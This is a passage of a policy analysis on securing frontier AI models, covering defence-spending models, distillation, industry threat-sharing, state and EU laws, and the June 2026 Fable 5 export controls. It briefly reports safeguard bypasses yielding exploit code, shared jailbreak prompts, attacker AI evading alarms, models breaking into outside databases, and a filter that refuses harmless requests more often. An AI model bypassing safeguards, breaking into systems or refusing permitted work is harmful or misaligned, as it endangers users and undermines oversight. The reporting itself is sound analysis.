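Firms do not necessarily spend more on defence when attacks become cheaper. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a firm and an attacker racing to find the same hole. The firm first decides how much to spend on finding and fixing holes. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search, if at all. If the firm finds holes at a rate m, and a rate of M would make the attacker give up, the chance of a successful attack is 1 − √(m/M) whenever m is below M. Halving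 the cost of an attack doubles M.

In the model, the firm can also shorten a break-in after it starts, but that does not help once someone has copied the weights, so the table uses the version in which the firm can improve only prevention. In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative numbers, the firm loses 8 and the attacker gains 4 if an attack succeeds. The firm starts with m at 1, and each further unit of m costs it 0.6.

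| Cost of a unit of attack effort | What it would cost the firm to deter attacks | What the firm chooses to spend | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 58% |

As attacks get cheaper, the firm at first spends more to keep deterring them. Once attack effort costs less than 0.6, deterrence is no longer worth the price to the firm, so it cuts its spending and accepts some successful attacks. Deterrence may still be worthwhile for the public. When attack effort costs 0.25, deterrence is worth paying for if a successful attack does at least 19.2 in total harm, which is only 2.4 times the firm's own loss.

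The table assumes that AI makes only attacks cheaper. If the firm's own cost of finding and fixing holes also fell from 0.6 to 0.25, deterrence would again be worth buying, at a price of 3.75. The result therefore depends largely on whether AI reduces the cost of attack faster than the cost of defence.

AI developers have one advantage, because they can use their best models to search their own networks for flaws before anyone else has access to models that good. But they have to fix those flaws without breaking anything, which takes longer than finding them. Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because defenders need evaluations and approvals first.

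In Bono's model, the attacker's AI also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to avoid its alarms. Suppose a firm has reduced an attacker's chance of success from 20% to about 6%. If AI then makes attacks twice as potent and the firm's defence half as effective, the chance rises to about 17%. To get back to 6%, the firm would need nearly five times as much defence as before. In Bono's examples, firms respond to stronger attacks by investing more, whereas the firm in Majumdar and Chavan's model eventually invests less. Nobody has fitted either model to data from real AI companies, so the models don't show which response is more likely.

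Bono also finds that sharing information between a firm's own defences matters more when the firm has more to defend. Suppose attackers have ten possible ways into a firm, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops, and the firm has a fixed capacity to investigate warnings. With only one way in to defend, an extra unit of effort helps the defender twice as much as the attacker. When the firm spreads its capacity across all ten and its defences share nothing, an extra unit helps the attacker five times as much as the defender. If a warning about one way in is half as useful for each of the others, an extra unit again helps the defender slightly more than the attacker.

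Bono argues that the same is true across companies, because some attacks show up only when several victims compare what they have seen. Each company would bear the cost of sharing its warnings but get little of the benefit, so companies would share too little. Bono does not prove this part mathematically, but it fits the American agencies' reports that copiers using distillation split their requests among several providers to avoid notice.

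## Can firms solve the problem together?

Distillation gives rival AI firms their best reason to cooperate on security, because the same copiers target all of them and each firm holds only part of the evidence.

### What firms gain by combining their records

A copier that spreads its requests over several providers can keep each share small enough to pass for ordinary variation in traffic. Suppose four providers each receive about 10,000 requests of a certain kind a day, with a standard deviation of 1,000. If a copier adds 1,500 a day at each, every provider sees a rise of 1.5 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one day in fifteen.

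The four providers' combined traffic typically varies by only 2,000 requests a day, because unrelated ups and downs partly cancel out. The copier's 6,000 requests therefore raise the total by three standard deviations, an increase that would happen by chance about one day in 740. One provider could reach the same confidence by watching for four days, so here pooling mainly saves time. That matters because a copier like MiniMax can switch to a new model within a day.

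Pooling also reduces false accusations. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a copier, and each provider's alarm catches 90% of copiers but also flags 1% of honest customers. Only 8% of customers flagged by one provider are copiers, compared with 89% of those flagged independently by two. The real improvement would be smaller, because an honest customer with unusual habits may look suspicious to both.

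CNAS describes who holds the evidence and why it stays scattered.

| Who | What they can see | What discourages sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI | Their direct customers' questions, account details, network addresses and habits | Competition and privacy law |
| Cloud companies, such as Amazon | The same, for customers who use a model through the cloud | Privacy promises: Amazon guarantees not to show developers what its customers ask |
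| Routing services, such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many models | Which customer sent each request | They earn money from each request and have no duty to share |
| "Transfer stations", which resell access without permission | Anything from very little to everything | Hiding their customers is their business |

An American forum could bring together everyone in this table except the transfer stations. CNAS found that the most popular reseller of Claude had made over 50,000 sales, and that one operator lists banned accounts as a normal business cost. A copier can also run its own routing software, so no outside company has a record linking its accounts. But it cannot hide its questions, because they have to reach the model to be answered.

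### Why firms hold back

Suppose six firms can each share a warning about a copier. A firm gives up 3 to share its warning, and each of the six firms, including the one that shares, gains 1. Each firm ends up with 3 (6 − 3) if all six share and 0 if none does. But whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 2 if it keeps quiet, so the firms face a six-player prisoner's dilemma.

Two changes could get firms to share. If the cost of sharing falls below 1, each firm will share for its own benefit. Or the group can give warnings only to firms that contribute. Each firm then has to choose between contributing, for a payoff of 3, and leaving, for a payoff of 0.

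Much of the downside of sharing information is the risk of revealing too much. Firms share less if they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a paper by the industry non-profit Frontier Model Forum (2026). A firm that describes a successful attack admits that its defences failed, and may also show rivals how it detects attacks.

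Firms also have to consider competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not break it. The think tank FDD (2026) points out that their statement does not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Records of how many answers each customer buys are close to that kind of information. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but the Department of Justice notice left the 2014 statement in force.

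Privacy law adds to the uncertainty. The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about their customers. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS says it is unsettled whether the exception covers sharing across a whole industry.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of competition law is a central reason developers do not work together more. Its writers advised the sponsors of a bill that would change the law, so they are not neutral. Firms may also find it easier to blame the law than to admit they would rather not help a rival. OpenAI is fighting both xAI and Apple in court over trade secrets.

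### What firms share now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as prompts that get past safeguards; threats, such as signs of an attempted break-in; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. This should make disclosure less risky, because rivals are not allowed to use what a firm reveals about its weaknesses to improve their own products or win customers.

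In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of successful attacks on safeguards and information about security vulnerabilities. The Forum says the exchange has improved members' security, but gives no figures for how much each member contributes or how many attacks members have stopped. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six firms contribute or some mostly receive what others share.

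OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun using the Forum to detect distillation, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The effort seems modest. Just Security reports that Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that competition law had made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not yet discussed how to stop it. In written evidence to a House subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what firms may share, above all about distillation.

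In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called for wider sharing. That does not remove the legal risk, because the three agencies do not enforce competition law and cannot stop a private company from suing.

CNAS had made more detailed proposals in June 2026. It wants the Department of Justice and the FTC to state that firms may share signs of distillation, as long as they leave out the content of customers' conversations. It also wants an industry forum, perhaps an enlarged Frontier Model Forum, that would include xAI and the American routing services. The routing services have a reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models. The NSA would tell firms who is behind suspicious accounts, and CAISI would write guidance for smaller developers.

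The forum's main tool would be a shared database of hashes, short codes calculated from text. If two providers submit the same hash, they have almost certainly received the same prompt, but neither has to show the prompt to the other. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members use hashes to find and remove terrorist material.

Sharing hashes may work less well against distillation. People who spread a terrorist video usually repost the same video, but someone copying a model can have an AI reword every question, and even a small difference in wording changes an ordinary hash completely. Some hashes stay similar when the wording changes a little, but they also reveal more about the text. Shared payment details and network addresses may be more useful.

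CNAS also proposes measures that only a government can take. The United States would put foreign resellers on a trade blacklist, and the president would declare a national emergency to ban American companies from serving named copiers.

### The law that protects firms that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the government. It expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it through short extensions, but it has sometimes lapsed between them. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

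The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, the chair of the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. In December, House members introduced a stopgap bill that would briefly extend the Act again (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A long renewal looks more likely in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate, because Maggie Hassan, the committee's likely next chair, co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

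The lapses are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange information about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he has not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. This is only weak evidence that established partners depend less on the law than its supporters imply, because firms probably expected Congress to restore the protection each time. It also may not apply to rival AI developers, who are more like newcomers than established partners.

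The Act might not cover distillation even if Congress renews it. Daniel thinks its current definitions could cover much of what AI firms need to share, but would like Congress to add distillation explicitly. CNAS thinks distillation fits them poorly, because a distiller misuses a commercial service rather than breaking into a network.

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect firms that work together against several AI risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. To qualify, a firm would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks.

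The bill would also protect agreements to delay developing or releasing AI, which are much more controversial. Unlike sharing a list of suspicious accounts, delaying a product limits what customers can buy. When AI firms sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (building barriers against competitors), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". These objections hardly apply to sharing threat data, so Congress might find it easier to protect that in a separate bill.

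### What happened when sharing was easy

The best-known older scheme is the American financial sector's information-sharing centre, which began in 1999 and has thousands of members. Better public figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government service that started in 2016 under the 2015 Act. Members' computers exchange signs of attacks, such as the addresses of malicious websites, and the Act protects members from liability for doing so.

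In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving data from the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service, but only six were supplying any. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of cyber threat indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. An earlier inspection had found that much of the information lacked the context members needed to act on it. Nobody has shown how many attacks the service prevented.

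The six-firm example predicts this when anyone can receive warnings without sending them. Legal protection reduced the drawbacks of sharing, but apparently not by enough. The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with the problem by requiring every member to contribute. Members can meet such a rule with material of little value, so somebody has to judge the quality of contributions as well as count them.

AI developers should find this easier than the government service did. There are only a few of them, they deal with each other constantly, and they would soon notice if one never contributed. They are also more likely to face the same attacker.

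### What cooperation cannot reach

Companies outside a group can undo much of its work. A copier blocked by six developers can move to a seventh whose model is nearly as good. The American agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese firms distilled, and its developer, xAI, does not belong to the Forum. Chinese developers can also learn from each other's models, so a skill that one has copied may soon spread to the rest.

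Common standards can help firms adopt measures that are cheap but unpopular with customers. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, recommend that developers check the identity of their heaviest users. A firm that does this alone may lose honest customers to a rival that doesn't, but customers have no reason to switch if every firm does it.

Cooperation is harder when defences are expensive. A firm can send the same warning to five others at almost no extra cost, but each firm has to pay for its own secure data centre. Where meeting the full SL5 standard would cost firms more than they stand to lose from theft, sharing information does not change that. If firms agreed to pay for it anyway, each would be tempted to underspend, and could easily do so without the others noticing.

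American nuclear operators cooperated on expensive safety measures. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects and grades every member's plants. They had a strong shared interest in safety, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them, and a federal regulator could close their plants. AI firms may have less reason to cooperate on security, since a theft of model weights might never become public and could even help the victim's rivals.

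OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning something similar, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the authority would set rules for reporting security incidents and approve independent auditors. Auditors could give each firm better evidence that its rivals are keeping their promises, which an assurance game requires. But the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

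Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA has power over brokers because American law requires nearly all who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI developer that found the new authority's rules too expensive could leave.

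## Can one government make its own firms secure?

Firms can easily abandon voluntary cooperation when the defences are expensive, but they cannot opt out of a law. If every firm in a country has to meet the same standard, tightening security no longer puts a firm at a disadvantage to its domestic competitors.

For the two firms that share a secret, defence costs 7 each and losing the secret costs 6 each, so neither defends without government intervention. Suppose the government fines any firm that doesn't defend. If A expects B to defend, A must choose between paying 7 and losing 6 plus the fine, so any fine above 1 is enough. If A expects B not to defend, A expects to lose the secret either way, so only a fine above 7 will persuade it to defend. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine must be above 4 in the first case and above 28 in the second.

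A national law does not bind firms abroad, however. If a third firm in another country knows the same secret and guards it badly, the first two will have spent 14 for nothing. A leading country could also lose its lead if its rules slow research. If rules slowed American research by 25%, the seven-month lead over China that Epoch AI measured would last a little over two years. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes better security would not slow the follower.

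### What the state laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American law on frontier AI. Its main duties apply to developers that earn over $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must each publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights".

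SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. A developer that promises SL2 and delivers it complies with the law, while one that promises SL4 and delivers SL3 does not. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less. The law also allows clauses that let a firm relax its safeguards when a rival does, and a developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does prohibit a firm from quietly ignoring its own policy or making misleading statements about it in bad faith.

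In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stronger California bill, SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity protections before a developer started training a model, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation. That would be up to $20 million on a $200 million training run, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

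New York's RAISE Act takes effect in its amended form in January 2027 and has similar requirements. The main difference is the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under the Act, which California's agency lacks. The department has regulated cybersecurity at banks for almost a decade and requires them to take specific measures such as encryption and regular penetration tests. It might try to require similar measures to protect model weights, though developers could argue in court that a law about publishing frameworks does not authorise this.

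The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also begins to apply in January 2027, when large developers must file a statement of who they are and who owns them. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later, along with the Act's most useful addition, a yearly audit by an outside body with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor may see the parts of the framework the developer withholds from the public, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with sensitive passages removed. Rivals could then learn whether a firm keeps its promises without learning how its defences work. However, the auditor checks only compliance, so a firm with a weak framework could still pass.

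All three state laws require a developer to report the theft of its weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it in secret, the developer would not have to report it. The laws' required topics also leave out algorithmic insights and distillation.

The three laws are so alike that they amount to a de facto national standard, and OpenAI has endorsed them as one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets.

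### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets a vague standard. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and most leading American developers have signed at least its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act.

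Under the code, a developer names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include disloyal staff and outside attackers not working for a state. This target is close to RAND's SL3. The developer then adopts the code's listed measures or alternatives that work as well. The measures include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every device that holds them and having outsiders test the defences. The code sensibly exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal such a model.

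| Law | Sets a level of security? | When a developer must report stolen weights | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Within 15 days, if the theft led to death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, but the regulator can write rules | Within 72 hours, if the theft led to death or injury | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | No, but auditors check compliance from 2028 | Within 72 hours, if the theft led to death or injury | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
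| EU, AI Act and code | Yes, "adequate" protection | Within five days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The Illinois fines are those given in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The size of the fine matters if a law is meant to make firms spend more on security than suits them. In the earlier example, a developer spends $370 million on security although the public would want it to spend $960 million. Spending the larger sum would leave the developer about $300 million worse off, after counting the theft losses it avoids. The American fines are far too small to change that decision. A European fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would reach $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but it would fully deter underspending only if the company were certain to be fined. The European Commission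 has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026.

European law also binds American and Chinese firms that sell their models in Europe. A large market can therefore set rules for foreign developers, unless they would rather leave than comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state's.

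### SB 53 after a year, and the bills in Congress

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) reviewed the first year after SB 53 passed. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design and disclose their own safeguards and public bodies check their claims. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Models broke into outside databases that same year, so the government already needs this information. This review does not show that SB 53 has made weights safer, and the law will not produce much evidence on whether it has, because it lets firms report so few thefts.

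The main federal proposal would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. It would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including how developers secure unpublished weights. Developers would need yearly audits, and the theft of weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

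The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a stricter test. Licensed inspectors would judge whether these developers' safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developers follow their own policies. An inspector could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves inspectors a lot of discretion.

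The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that certain acts by a model, such as helping with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The state laws use nearly the same definition. This definition covers some of the harm that a theft could do to outsiders, but not the loss of a national lead in AI, which is what Washington fears most from Chinese espionage. Firms could therefore satisfy an inspector and still spend less on security than the government would like.

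Two other House bills would deal with parts of the problem. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Ted Lieu's office, the AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about security breaches. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to be able to shut down a dangerous model. A kill switch would not help against theft, because a thief would run the copy on machines the developer does not control. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will need to be reintroduced.

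### What China restricts

China's known measures protect people and methods more than model weights, which its leading developers mostly release publicly. Since 2020, companies have needed a licence to export certain AI technologies, including algorithms that personalise recommendations. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to any documents or data that bear on national security, which could include a laboratory's research notes.

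The government also seems to restrict travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the visitors would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. If such rules apply to every firm, no firm loses staff to a domestic competitor because of them, though some researchers may emigrate while they can.

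### Punishing the thief

Governments can also try to deter theft by punishing thieves. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets, and up to fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign state. The charge of intending to benefit a foreign state is hard to prove, as Linwei Ding's acquittal on it showed. Prosecutors also have to get the defendant into custody, so the Act is a reasonable threat to an employee in California who is offered a bribe, but barely a threat to a government hacker in Beijing or Pyongyang.

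Sanctions can reach companies that a court cannot. Under a law that took effect in January 2023, the president must sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. The effect depends on how much the target has to lose, so sanctions would matter to Alibaba but may hardly affect a start-up with no American customers.

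The Commerce Department also keeps a trade blacklist of foreign firms that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. S&P Global (2026), citing CSIS, reported in July that the department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Over the same period, the department asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

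The blacklist works badly against distillation. Z.AI has been on it since January 2025 under its old name, Zhipu, yet the American agencies accuse it of distilling American models. The list restricts exports, and the Commerce Department has traditionally held that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces this view through three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. If that view is right, an American company could sell its model's answers to a blacklisted developer without breaking export law. The House voted in January 2026 to let the department control remote access too, but the bill was still pending in June. In April, a House committee approved a separate bill that targets foreign distillers directly.

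### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as if it already had power over remote access. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine developers' most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work.

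Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, according to Just Security. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models, even inside the United States and even as an Anthropic employee. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, as it announced that day in *Statement on the US government directive to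 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On 26 June, a second letter allowed listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 was available again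 on 1 July.

The government argued that a dangerous model had faulty safeguards and that its maker would not act. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risks and not, as the press had reported, on a call from Amazon's chief executive.

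Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. These are the company's own tests, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders publicly supported Anthropic's argument. The government has published no evidence for its view. If Anthropic is right, foreign spies could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

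The legal basis was also doubtful. The rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners. The order also depended on treating a model's reply as an export of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the risk of distillation could justify this, and answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but under the rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting the source code. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on similar grounds on 23 June.

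Other critics objected to how the government had acted. Four members of Congress, two from each party and including Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by one standard. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review. European politicians complained that Washington had shown it could switch off a service they relied on.

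Anthropic accepts government control in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block dangerous models after outside assessment, with safeguards against political favouritism. Critics had reason to suspect favouritism here, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. But the government also got OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first, though by request rather than by order.

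The order did little to make model weights harder to steal. It mainly restricted what customers could do with a model that was still on Anthropic's servers, and a licence requirement would not have stopped a spy who had copied the weights. It also barred foreign employees, which may have kept out some of the people best able to fix the safeguards. And it lacked the main advantage of a national rule, because it burdened one developer and left its competitors free to take its customers.

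The June order gave other developers a reason to join the voluntary scheme. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if it can lead to a shutdown. It proposes that the government publish its criteria in advance, act only on a written finding from its testing centre, CAISI, and let emergency orders lapse after 30 days. Firms that exchange warnings with each other have a similar worry, because the report that led to the June order came from one of Anthropic's partners.

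## Have international agreements against economic espionage worked?

National laws bind a country's own firms but not foreign intelligence services, so governments have tried to restrain each other's spies by agreement. The most important agreement came in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for their countries' companies. Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply around that time, but the fall began more than a year before the promise, and by the end of 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking it.

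### Spying for security and spying for profit

American officials have long argued that a state may spy to protect itself but should not spy to make its companies richer. In *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, the law professor Rascoff traces this rule to the Nixon administration. The president's intelligence advisory board discussed whether spies should help American carmakers against Japanese competitors, and decided against it, partly because of conflicts of interest.

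Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, wanted to drop the American rule against collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but he gave way when his senior staff protested. After the Cold War, some members of Congress urged the agency to take up commercial espionage, and it again declined. The rule first appeared in a public document with legal force in January 2014, when President Obama issued a directive on surveillance in response to Edward Snowden's leaks. The directive lets agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its allies.

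The rule has large exceptions. Agencies may warn a company that foreign spies are after its secrets, or tell it that a competitor is bribing officials. They may spy on foreign trade negotiators to help American ones. They may also collect a company's secrets for national security, even if an American firm profits.

Officials usually defend the rule by saying that the government could not fairly choose which American company should receive a stolen secret. Rascoff doubts this explanation, because the officials' favourite example is Boeing, which has no significant American competitor in its main business. He suggests that the rule keeps the CIA from becoming a research department for big business, and that it suits the way CIA officers see themselves. Robert Gates, a former director, liked to quote an officer who would give his life for his country, "but not for a company". If Rascoff is right,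 the rule depends heavily on the habits of one agency. He warns that it might weaken as the NSA does more of the spying, because NSA staff seldom risk their lives and the agency's lawyers may make full use of the exceptions.

A less flattering explanation is self-interest. Goldsmith, whose account Rascoff discusses, argues that the United States has little to gain from stealing trade secrets for its firms and a lot to lose when others do it. A ban on such theft therefore suits it, especially if it is still allowed to spy on trade talks, where its agencies are strongest. *Soft Spying* (2014), a blog post published by the Russian International Affairs Council, adds that most countries believe they own little that America would want to steal.

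Rascoff objects that the United States kept to the rule even when it would have gained by breaking it, and that other rich countries with valuable secrets did not adopt it. Researchers often say that France, for example, spies for its firms. These are good reasons to think that Americans sincerely believe in the rule. But a rival deciding whether to accept it will care more that it mainly benefits the country with the most secrets worth stealing.

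### How the 2015 promise came about

In February 2013, the security company Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of having stolen from companies for years. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded and irresponsible. A few months later, Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance made it awkward for Washington to complain about other countries' hacking.

The United States then turned to threats. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company that had bought Mandiant, describes the main steps. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies for trade secrets, the first such charges against employees of a foreign state. In August they charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over designs for American military aircraft, although America's own rule allows states to steal military secrets of this sort. In April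 2015 Obama authorized the government to freeze the property of foreign hackers. By the end of that August, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals.

Nine days before his September summit with Xi in Washington, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

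On 25 September the two presidents announced they had agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give companies a competitive advantage. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) use the same English wording, so what the two sides had said was not in dispute. The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year, and set up a hotline.

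The agreements had large gaps. Spying for security remained acceptable, and nobody defined where it ended. The promise also did not cover hackers whom a government does not knowingly support. At the joint press conference, recorded in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said he completely understood that Xi could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. The agreements included no inspections or agreed penalties. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions", and kept the option of sanctions.

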